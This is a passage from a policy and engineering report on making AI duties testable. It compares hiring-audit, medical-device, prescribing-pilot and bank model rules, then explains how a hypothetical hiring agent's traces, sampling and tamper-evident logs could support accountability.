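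But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied with it, although a rejected candidate could use the figure in a discrimination suit. The law doesn't require a margin of error either. The ratio was 0.80 both for the full month and for the day when the agent recommended 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.75 to 0.85 for the month and from about 0.58 to 1.11 for the day.

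It also matters a great deal which applicants go into the calculation. Suppose the employer's 12,000 applicants were divided evenly between warehouse and office posts:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse posts | 1,200 of 3,000 (40%) | 1,200 of 3,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Office posts | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 240 of 3,000 (8%) | 0.40 |
| All posts | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 1,440 of 6,000 (24%) | 0.80 |

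An audit of all posts together would find a ratio at the four-fifths threshold, even though women who applied for office work were less than half as likely as men to get an interview. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't address this difference between pooled and position-level ratios. The guidance also lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its example appears to merge them. If the vendor added data from three more employers of the same size, each recommending 30% of men and 30% of women, the pooled ratio would rise to 0.95.

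### Who complied

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires, searching as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

Finding 18 audits among 391 employers looks like a compliance rate of about 5%, but the true rate could be much higher or lower. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and an employer that decides it isn't doesn't have to publish an audit. The compliance rate would be 90% if 20 of the employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer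 has broken the law, and the paper's title refers to this problem.

Employers' discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of those in the study reported ratios above 0.80. Perhaps the tools were fair by this measure, or perhaps employers with worse results decided that the law didn't cover them. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 has a good reason to do so, because publishing the figure invites a lawsuit, while staying quiet risks a fine that starts at no more than $500 for a first violation. (Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day of use counts separately, so the total could become substantial if anyone enforced it.)

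The city did little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement by the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the agency had found one. The instances are only potential because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about coverage as the students, but the gap suggests that the agency missed a lot that it could have seen.

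The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025). Those are the cases where a regulator is most needed. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), which may lead to more active enforcement.

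Records from daily use could help settle whether the law applies to the hiring agent. The employer might argue that its recruiters give the agent's ranking no more weight than their own reading of the CV. If the log shows that they changed 12 of 12,000 recommendations in a month, that argument would be hard to believe. But an inspector would first have to know that the agent existed, and then ask for the log.

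Even a covered employer that complies fully can miss a fault for a long time. If the surname fault entered the software the day after an audit, it could affect 330 applicants a month, or 3,960 before the next audit was due. That audit might show a lower ratio for women, but not why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can meet the legal requirements by calculating the ratios without examining any traces.

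The law did give auditors a common calculation, which made it possible for Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) to build software that automates much of the audit, as they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list data requirements and data reliability among the remaining problems.

### Medical devices: limits agreed before the change

Unlike New York's employers, makers of medical devices can't decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them. If a device needs authorisation, the company must get it from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the device. This used to create a different problem for AI, because a company might need a new authorisation each time it retrained its model.

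Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application to the FDA. Once the FDA has authorised those changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains. The FDA first issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

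Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The second part is the important one for measurement because it includes the tests each update must pass and the acceptance limits, which are the results that count as a pass.

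A hypothetical program flags brain bleeds on scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it once a year on scans from new hospitals, provided that the new version detects at least 90% of bleeds, with 95% confidence. If the new version finds 465 of 500 bleeds in the test set, or 93%, the lower end of the confidence interval is just above 90% and the update can go out. If it finds 93 of only 100 bleeds, the rate is the same, but the lower end is about 86%, so the update fails. The plan wouldn't cover lowering the limit to 85% after seeing the result, so the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA.

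The hiring agent's provider also sets its thresholds before testing, under Article 9 of the AI Act, but nobody else has to agree to them. Under a plan like the FDA's, an authority could have required in advance that any new language model be tested on CVs with former surnames, or that the impact ratio be calculated for each type of post. The AI Act has a limited equivalent, since a change that the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment isn't a substantial modification. For hiring systems, however, the provider carries out that assessment itself.

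A change control plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and it tests them mainly on data collected beforehand, so an update could pass and then do badly at a hospital with different scanners. The approach also depends on knowing the correct answer. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a brain bleed, but an employer can't establish whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

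The FDA's approach also doesn't settle how accurate medical AI should be in general. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah ties the amount of checking to the number of patients. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Oversight loosens in three stages:

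| Stage | Patients | Check by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | About the next 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

(Some reports have the second stage ending at the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, described it as the next 500 or so in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.)

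The first stage protects its patients well but provides limited evidence about the risk to later patients. If the physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 600 prescriptions without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 50 serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions, which may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for heart medicine.

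Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, and Fadul mentions more than 10,000 cases tested before the launch. But clinicians can agree with a wrong recommendation, and their disagreements could be harmless differences of taste or signs of serious mistakes.

As the company and the press describe the stages, they depend on how many patients the system has treated. Neither mentions an error rate that would keep the pilot in its first stage. If there is one, it would belong in the safety protocol attached to the state's contract with the company. A better design would make the move to the second stage depend on how well the system performs, for example by allowing no more than one serious error in the first 100 prescriptions.

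Another weakness is that Fadul, who works for the company, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. But Nolla must send the state monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes observed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also lets state-vetted auditors get data to validate the results, with patients' details de-identified. It forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

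The state's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, notes that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that oversight doesn't have to loosen automatically on a schedule. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI system helps renew existing prescriptions. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because renewals need clinical reassessment. The pilot continued, but in November a practitioner was still authorising every request, Tanner reports.

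A Utah draft law of 24 November would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider judging each patient's output individually before the patient receives it, with the power to alter or refuse it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists what the draft excludes, including sampling, checks after the fact, and review by someone with too many outputs or too little time to judge them. Only the first stage of the Nolla pilot would qualify. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

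This definition would also be useful outside medicine. A recruiter who reviews 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. It's unclear whether that is adequate oversight under the EU AI Act. Under a rule like Utah's, the employer would have to argue that 72 seconds is enough to judge a candidate, and the log could show how long the recruiter took.

The draft leaves some questions to juries, such as whether a reasonable clinician would have caught an AI's error. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment suggesting that measured performance could affect how juries answer. Brown University researchers asked 652 adults, acting as mock jurors, to read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were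 false alarms, the share fell by 24 percentage points, to 48.8%.

### Banks and their models

Banks have checked their models against actual outcomes for longer than most users of AI have. A credit model predicts how many borrowers will default, and within a year or two the bank finds out how many did. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, turned this practice into guidance known as SR 11-7. Large banks generally treated the guidance much like a law, though it wasn't one, because examiners looked at how the banks managed their models.

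On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the main elements:

- **Validation** assesses whether the model performs as expected, generally before its first use. It includes checking whether the design and assumptions make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
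- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

The people who challenge a model should have the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Standing matters because an analyst who finds a fault but can't get anyone to act on it adds very little protection.

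Suppose a bank's model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 260 do. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely push the number above about 230, so the bank should investigate. The model might be wrong, or a recession might have hit many borrowers at once. The bank can at least compare its forecast with what happened to a known group of borrowers. The guidance lets the bank set its own performance thresholds, but the bank has more reason than the hiring employer to set them sensibly, since it loses money when borrowers default. That incentive covers only the loans it makes. If it wrongly refuses a loan, it sees no default and learns little from the mistake, like an employer that turns away a good candidate.

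The guidance also applies to models that a bank buys. Even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods, the guidance recommends that the bank monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. An employer could likewise count the hiring agent's recommendations and interview a random sample of rejected candidates without the software company's code.

The revision is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, so supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The old guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the revision lets the frequency vary with the model.

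It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaces a conventional statistical model for scoring loan applicants with an agent that reads bank statements and recommends whom to refuse, the most detailed guidance no longer applies, although the agent is probably harder to check. The bank's general duties to manage risk still apply, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, but they don't specifically require outcomes analysis.

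The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned. The agencies could have kept the part about comparing predictions with outcomes for every system that decides on loans, because that comparison doesn't depend on how the system works. There is a case for waiting on the rest, since rules written for the agents of early 2026 would already be out of date.

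### What made a duty testable

An outsider can test whether an organisation has met a duty if the duty has a named metric, a defined population, someone with the power to check, and a consequence for failing. None of the schemes is equally strong on all four:

| | Metric | Population | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratio | Candidates assessed by a covered tool, but employers judge coverage and vendors can pool data | An independent auditor; the city agency | Fines for a missing audit, none for a bad ratio |
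| FDA change control plan | Agreed for each device, with acceptance limits | Test cases described in the plan | The manufacturer, using tests the FDA has authorised | A failed update can't go out under the plan |
| Utah acne pilot | Physicians' judgement of each prescription | First 100 patients, about 500 more, then a sample | Physicians, including one from the company; the state | Physicians can block prescriptions in stage 1; the company remains liable |
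| US bank guidance | Predictions against outcomes, with the bank's own thresholds | The model's customers or loans | The bank's validators; bank examiners | None for ignoring the guidance alone |

Local Law 144 has the clearest metric of the four schemes, but its effect is the hardest to judge because nobody knows how many employers it covers. Students found no audit at 373 of 391 employers, a problem that a more sophisticated fairness metric wouldn't have solved. The FDA's scheme has no single metric for all devices, yet it is probably the strongest, mainly because manufacturers have to come to the regulator before they can sell anything, whereas in New York the regulator has to find the employers.

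The city could fix much of this without requiring a licence for hiring software. It could make every employer above a certain size state each year whether it uses software to score or rank candidates and, if it thinks the tool isn't covered, explain why. The city could then compare the number of published audits with the number of employers using these tools. An employer that answered "no" while an agent rejected 8,760 people a month would have made a false statement, which an inspector could check against the vendor's customer list.

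## How do current AI systems record what they do?

Once an inspector has found an employer that uses a hiring agent, the agent's trace is usually the best evidence about any one decision. Tools for recording traces are easy to get, and storage costs little at this scale, but by default the tools leave out much of what an investigator would need.

### One application, step by step

Suppose application 4471 arrives on the morning of 3 January 2028. The candidate has ten years of experience, but the database holds her work history under a former surname. The agent's trace of this run might have 15 entries, of which these are the main ones:

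| No. | Parent | Operation | Content worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Process application 4471 | The CV as received, the final result |
| 2 | 1 | Retrieve the job description | The text retrieved |
| 3 | 1 | Model call: read the CV and plan the next step | Prompt, model and version, output (a request to search her work history) |
| 4 | 1 | Tool call: search work history | The surname searched, the answer (no records) |
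| 5 | 4 | Run the database query | The query, the time it took |
| 6 | 1 | Model call: score the candidate | Prompt, model and version, output (38 out of 100, "little experience") |
| 7 | 1 | Recruiter approves the rejection | Who, when, any change to the recommendation |
| 8 | 1 | Send the email | Text, recipient, the approval it relied on |

Engineers call each of these entries a span. A span describes one operation and records its start and end times, the ID of the whole trace, its own ID, and the ID of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. For example, the database query is part of the work-history search, which is part of the whole run. When an agent handles several applications at once, its entries are mixed together, and the IDs let software sort them into separate runs.

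Parent links record which operation ran inside which, but not whether one operation influenced another. The scoring call relied on the empty search result, yet the search isn't its parent. An engineer can find the connection only by reading the scoring call's prompt, which contains the empty result.

The recruiter's approval is probably the easiest span to lose, because she may click "approve" three hours later in a different program. Unless the software company passes the trace ID to that program, the approval is recorded in a separate log, and somebody has to match the two logs by application number and time.

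The full span for the work-history search might look like this:

```
trace_id:                    a41f…09
span_id:                     04
parent_span_id:              01
start:                       2028-01-03 10:14:07.212
end:                         2028-01-03 10:14:07.268
gen_ai.operation.name:       execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name:            work_history_search
gen_ai.tool.call.id:         call_7731
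gen_ai.tool.call.arguments:  {"surname": "Novak", "born": 1991}
gen_ai.tool.call.result:     {"records": []}
```

### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

The field names that begin with "gen_ai" come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Common names let one company's software read traces written by another's. For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires recording the type of operation and the name of the model's provider. It also recommends recording details such as the amount of text processed, the model's settings and the name of the model that responded.

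Recording prompts, outputs, tool arguments, tool results and retrieved documents is "opt-in", so by default the sample record would lack its last two lines. An engineer would learn only that the agent ran a work-history search that finished in 56 milliseconds without an error.

OpenTelemetry's default is reasonable, because the content is often large and sensitive, and people who monitor server speed don't need to read CVs. For systems in real use, the project recommends storing the content separately, under stricter access rules, and putting a reference to it in the span. But the conventions' section on a common way to record these references was still marked "TODO" before the text moved to a new location in 2026. A software company therefore has to devise its own method, which an auditor's tools may not be able to follow.

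By contrast, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to Article 12 of the AI Act, recommends recording input and output data, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes that users make. It also suggests that, for each risk, the provider ask its developers whether the existing logs would capture the events that lead to it. Under the default settings, the logs would not capture the events that lead the agent to act on missing information.

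The conventions aren't finished either. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions to a dedicated repository in June. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the repository still had no official release on 21 August and listed the conventions' status as "Development", so field names may still change. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry says older tracing software should keep using the names from version 1.36 or earlier until the user opts in to the new ones.

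As a result, two parts of one agent can use different names for the same thing. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes teams that believe their traces follow version 1.37 but send older or non-standard data. One popular tracing library, OpenLLMetry, mixes newer names with old and custom ones. Another, OpenInference, is presented as compatible with OpenTelemetry but doesn't use its names for generative AI.

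A mismatch of this kind could cause an engineer to miss some of the people the agent has wronged. Suppose half of the agent's servers use an old name for the search result, and she looks for empty results under the new name. She would find about 165 of the 330 applications a month that the surname fault affects. The search would finish without an error message, so she might well believe she had found them all.

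Adding basic tracing for one common programming library takes a single line of code, according to Greptime (2026), although capturing prompts and outputs requires a further setting. Keeping the tracing correct takes more work, because developers must map each AI framework's operations to the conventions, test the result, and maintain it as the framework changes, according to a blog post from OpenTelemetry (2026).

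### Storage and sampling

If each run produces 15 spans of 20 kilobytes, 12,000 runs a month produce 180,000 spans, or 3.6 gigabytes. Six months of traces, at 21.6 gigabytes, would fit on a cheap memory stick. The earlier estimate of 24 gigabytes a month assumed 2 megabytes per application.

The CV files account for part of the difference between the two estimates. Repetition can account for another part, because the standard field for a model's input contains the chat history sent with each call. If the agent calls the model six times and each call adds 10 kilobytes to the history, the six records hold 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60 = 210 kilobytes, of which only 60 are new. A company can avoid this repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring to it in later records.

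Companies with far more traffic often keep only a sample of their traces. At the same 300 kilobytes per run, a chatbot with 10 million runs a month would produce 3 terabytes of traces a month. A random 1% sample would take up only 30 gigabytes and still contain 100,000 runs, which is plenty to estimate how often the chatbot fails or how long people wait for an answer.

For the hiring agent, a 10% sample would save about 3.2 gigabytes a month and throw away nine traces in ten. It would include about 33 of the 330 applications affected by the surname fault, enough for an engineer to discover the fault, but the company would have no trace for the other 297 people. For the candidate behind application 4471, there would be a 10% chance that anyone could reconstruct her case. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats logging by sampling alone as a compliance gap under the AI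 Act, which seems right for decisions about individuals.

More selective sampling has limits. Keeping every trace with an error would miss the surname fault, because the search ran without an error. Keeping every rejection would preserve 8,760 of 12,000 traces, discarding only 27% and leaving no successful candidates for comparison. If the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep the trace, it can't take the result into account. For a model call, OpenTelemetry recommends providing fields such as the requested model and the server address at that point, but these can't show that a later search will return no results.

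A better compromise is to keep all the content and sample only the technical data. OpenTelemetry allows software to upload prompts and outputs to separate storage whether or not it keeps the trace. The company would need to store the application number with each upload, because any reference in a span is lost if the span is discarded.

### How to tell whether somebody has changed the log

An ordinary log is a file or database that anyone with the right password can edit. Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes. Changing a single letter of a CV changes its fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different texts with the same fingerprint.

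In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the candidate's score, and keeps the last two digits, starting from a fingerprint of 0. Suppose the agent scored three candidates 71, 76 and 55, and somebody later changes the 71 to 41 to make a rejection look justified.

| Entry | Original score | Original fingerprint | Altered score | Recalculated fingerprint |
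|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 71 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 76 | 89 | 76 | 99 |
| 3 | 55 | 22 | 55 | 52 |

If the forger changes only the score, entry 1 no longer matches its fingerprint. If he corrects that fingerprint as well, entry 2 no longer matches. He has to recalculate the whole chain, which then ends in 52 instead of 22, and anyone who kept a copy of the original 22 can tell that something has changed. (The toy version has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a change that still ends in 22. With SHA-256, he couldn't.)

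A **Merkle tree** combines fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With three entries, the software combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2, then combines the result with the fingerprint of entry 3. Changing any entry changes the root, just as it changes the final fingerprint in a chain. The company can also prove that one entry belongs to the log without showing the others. For entry 3, it supplies only that entry and the combined fingerprint of the other two. With the simple chain, proving that entry 1 belongs to the log would mean handing over every later entry, including other candidates' data.

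These proofs stay small as the log grows. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype that records agents' actions in a Merkle tree. A proof for one entry among 10,000 took 448 bytes, or 14 fingerprints, and a proof for one of the hiring agent's 180,000 spans a month would need no more than 18. The prototype handled about 400 actions a second. At that rate it could record a month of the agent's work in under eight minutes, so speed is not a good reason to leave out tamper evidence.

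**Signature.** The software company can sign the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. This stops outsiders from passing off a forged log as the company's, but the company can still alter an entry, recalculate the tree and sign the new root. Zhang also acknowledges that someone with full administrator access can stop the recording program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. In a dispute about the hiring agent, that person might work for the company under investigation.

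The company can send the log's root hash to an independent timestamping service every night and get back a signed, dated receipt. If somebody alters a January entry in March, the new root won't match January's receipt. The employer should also keep copies of the receipts, since a dishonest company could discard its own. A forger could still change a day's entries before that night's deadline, but few people learn of a complaint that quickly.

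None of these methods reveals an event that was never logged. If the agent also scored a fourth candidate while the logging program was down, the chain of three entries would still end in 22, with a valid signature and a genuine timestamp. Numbering the entries would expose a deletion but not an unlogged event, which never gets a number. Zhang's design reduces the problem by making agents act through the program that keeps the log, but an agent that found another route to the email server would still leave no entry.

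The practical remedy is to compare the log with a record that the logging program doesn't control. If the mail server counted 12,000 emails to candidates in January and the log contains 11,940, then 60 are missing from the log. This works only if somebody makes the comparison and the mail server's records are complete.

### Evidence from practice

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a start-up preparing for the AI Act. The company makes training and support software for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was its AI governance officer, which gave him unusually good access but also a stake in the outcome.

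Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, on the company's own cloud servers in about 32 person-hours over two working days. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was close. The tool now traces the company's AI workflows in development, testing and real use. One engineer said that customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, and that "now we can trace exactly what happened".

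Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that the installation only partly addresses Article 12, because the logs identify the client organisation but not the person who checked a result. They cite Article 12(3)(d), which applies only to remote biometric identification, and none of the company's products is high-risk. So this gap isn't a breach of Article 12, and a hiring agent with the same gap wouldn't breach Article 12(3)(d) either. In describing the installation, they don't say how long the company keeps the logs or whether anyone could alter them, which would matter more for a high-risk system.

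The missing name is still a practical weakness. If the hiring agent's log records only that "the employer" approved a rejection, nobody can tell whether a trained recruiter read the application or a script clicked "approve" through the employer's account. To add individual names, the start-up would have had to change its login and logging systems, and the names could have raised privacy problems.

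The study also suggests why logs turn out this way. The developers valued tracing because it helped them find bugs, but they rated the benefit of formal technical documentation beyond compliance as "negligible". Without prompting, engineers will probably record what they need for debugging, but they are less likely to add fields that only an auditor or a rejected candidate would need.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a way of asking. Working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 488 questions for providers of hiring systems that use another firm's language model. Several of the questions on Article 12 expose the limits of a default trace:

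| Question, in short | What a default OpenTelemetry trace would offer |
|---|---|
| Do the logs keep full content or only metadata (data such as times and model names)? | Only metadata |
| Do they record calls to outside models, with the outputs and versions? | The call and usually the version, but not the output |
| Can the company detect unauthorised changes or deletions? | Not without extra protection, such as a Merkle tree and outside timestamps |
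| Would replacing the language model count as a potential substantial modification? | At best, a new model name; a person must decide whether the change counts |
| How does the log record a deployer's decision to suspend the system? | Nothing, unless somebody adds an entry for it |

Punzi and colleagues don't define what counts as a passing answer to the questions, and they have yet to test them in user studies. At least one question also misreads the law, treating full reconstruction of events as a requirement of Article 20, which is about corrective action. But the questions are specific enough for an employer to send to a vendor before signing a contract, and a vendor that can't answer them probably hasn't thought much about its logs.

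The number of deployed agents that keep usable logs is harder to establish. Driouich and colleagues define five kinds of logging gap, including missing fields, retention of less than six months, and logs that nobody can link to a version of the system. They tested software that detects such gaps, using questionnaires about nine AI systems. Because the nine systems were assembled for that test, they can show that some of these gaps occur, but not how common they are.

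### The records that the supplier holds

Three companies each see a different part of what happened to application 4471. The employer sees the score, the recommendation and the email. The software company can record what it sent to the language model and what came back. The firm that supplies the model controls everything in between, including the model itself, any filters around it, and the decision to replace it with a newer version.

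The model version is the easiest detail to get wrong, because the name requested may not identify the model that responded. Suppose the software company always requests "model-x", and on 14 February the supplier points that name at a newer model. The employer notices that the share of candidates recommended has fallen from 27% to 25% and starts looking for a change in the applicants. The log will show the switch from "model-x-november" to "model-x-february" only if it contains the name of the model that responded as well as the name requested. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two names and recommends, but does not require, recording the name of the model that responded.

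OpenTelemetry warns that even the recorded supplier may be wrong, because some platforms pass requests on to other firms' models. The name of the responding model also comes from the supplier, which could change its filters or hidden instructions without changing the name. The software company's log wouldn't show such a change. The company could resubmit the same 200 test CVs every week and compare the scores, which would reveal a large change in behaviour but not its cause.

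The AI Act gives the software company some information about the model, but less than it gives the authorities. Punzi and colleagues point out that the documentation a supplier owes to companies that build on its model (Annex XII) is a strict subset of what it must give the AI Office and national authorities on request (Annex XI). The fuller version adds details of the training process and the reasons for important design choices. Neither annex covers records of individual calls, so neither would help anyone reconstruct what happened to application 4471.

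The software company's remaining option is its contract with the supplier. It should ask for the exact model version in every response, notice before any change, and retention of the supplier's records for as long as the software company keeps its own logs. Each response normally has an ID that lets both firms find the same call, provided the supplier hasn't deleted its copy. The AI Office can recommend voluntary contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues report that it hadn't yet published any. They also note that suppliers have most of the bargaining power, so a small vendor of hiring software may have to accept whatever terms the supplier offers.

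A model with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) avoids part of this problem. The software company can run it on its own servers, keep the exact version it used in January, and decide when to change it. An engineer can then be sure which model took an empty search result for a lack of experience, though she can't learn why just by reading the weights.

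## Which required properties can be measured while a system runs?

An engineer can read some of the required properties straight from the records. Others also require correct answers to compare against, information about the applicants, or far more cases than one employer handles in a month. For example, even a perfect trace of application 4471 wouldn't show whether its score of 38 out of 100 was right.

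| Property | What it takes besides the trace | When the employer could have a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, errors, tool use | Nothing | The same day |
| Correct reading of CVs | A person who compares a sample with the CVs | Within days |
| Consistency | Repeated runs on the same CV | Within days |
| Equal treatment | Each applicant's group, and enough applicants in each | Monthly, for large groups |
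| Few serious errors, where these are rare | Thousands of random checks, or a monitor with well-known error rates | After months |
| Good ranking | Later performance in the job | After a year for people hired, never for people rejected |

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, sorts monitoring by subject instead, into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers to collect problems and opinions, and doesn't test any methods. The hiring employer has two of the problems it describes: people who monitor functionality mostly struggle with how to measure it, while people who monitor compliance mostly struggle with what to measure.

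### What the trace shows directly

The start and end times in a trace show how long each run took. Engineers usually report the slowest 1% of runs as well as the average, because an average can hide slow runs. If 11,880 runs take 20 seconds and 120 take ten minutes, the average is still under 26 seconds. Failed calls, retries and blocked emails are just as easy to count.

Some useful counts are easy to get but easy to overlook. Suppose 600 applicants a month really have no work history in the database, and the surname fault adds 330 more empty answers. The total of 930 wouldn't alarm anyone if it had been about the same since the first day. A better check would list every application where the CV claims several years of work but the database returned nothing. The list would contain most of the people affected by the fault, along with some who exaggerated. Making it doesn't require knowing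 the correct score, because the two records contradict each other.

Teams tend to measure what is easy to measure, which people at NIST's workshops called the streetlight effect. Research has a similar bias. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of ethical properties such as fairness and privacy, drawn from 257 papers. Most of them assessed the model or its output, and only 27% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. None of the papers traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. A dashboard of successful database queries has the same weakness, because it measures one component without linking it to harm. The review stopped collecting papers in early 2024, so newer work may be better.

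### Accuracy when the right answer is missing

A recruiter who checks 200 random CVs a month can verify the reading accuracy that the provider declared under Article 15. The ranking is much harder. Say the employer hires 300 of the 3,240 people the agent recommended, and 270 of them are doing well a year later. If the people hired are typical of everyone recommended, 90% of the recommendations were good. (They probably aren't typical, because recruiters choose the best after an interview.) But how good the agent is at finding talent depends on the 8,760 people it rejected:

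| | If 5% of those rejected would have done well | If 30% would have |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates recommended | 2,916 | 2,916 |
| Good candidates rejected | 438 | 2,628 |
| Share of good candidates the agent found | 87% | 53% |

The employer's own data would look the same in both cases. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes ground truth after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and all three apply to hiring.

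Interviews with a random sample of rejected candidates would fill part of the gap. They would be more informative if the employer sampled more heavily just below the cut-off, where good candidates are probably more common. For example, it could interview 60 of the 1,000 people who narrowly missed the cut-off and 40 of the other 7,760. If 15 of the 60 and two of the 40 pass, the estimate is 25% of 1,000 plus 5% of 7,760, or 638 people. Applying the combined pass rate of 17% to all 8,760 would give 1,489, which is too high because people near the cut-off are over-represented in the sample.

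Complaints might lead an engineer to a serious fault, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that people ignore automated feedback requests or answer only when they are unhappy. Most rejected candidates also don't know what the agent did with their application.

An accurate system can also do badly on another property that people care about. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy, which means about 770 wrong decisions a day. On the day of an audit, 23% of its decisions had no explanation that met the required standard, and most of these were for transactions above $10,000. Pathak scored explanations by how much of the prediction they covered, whether two explanation methods agreed, and whether similar decisions got similar explanations over time. Software can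 calculate these scores without ground truth, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about why the model made a decision. This is one author's account of one system, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is.

### Drift

Because correct answers come late, many teams watch the inputs for drift. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), long used for credit models. It divides the inputs into groups and compares each group's share now with its share in a reference period, such as the tests before release:

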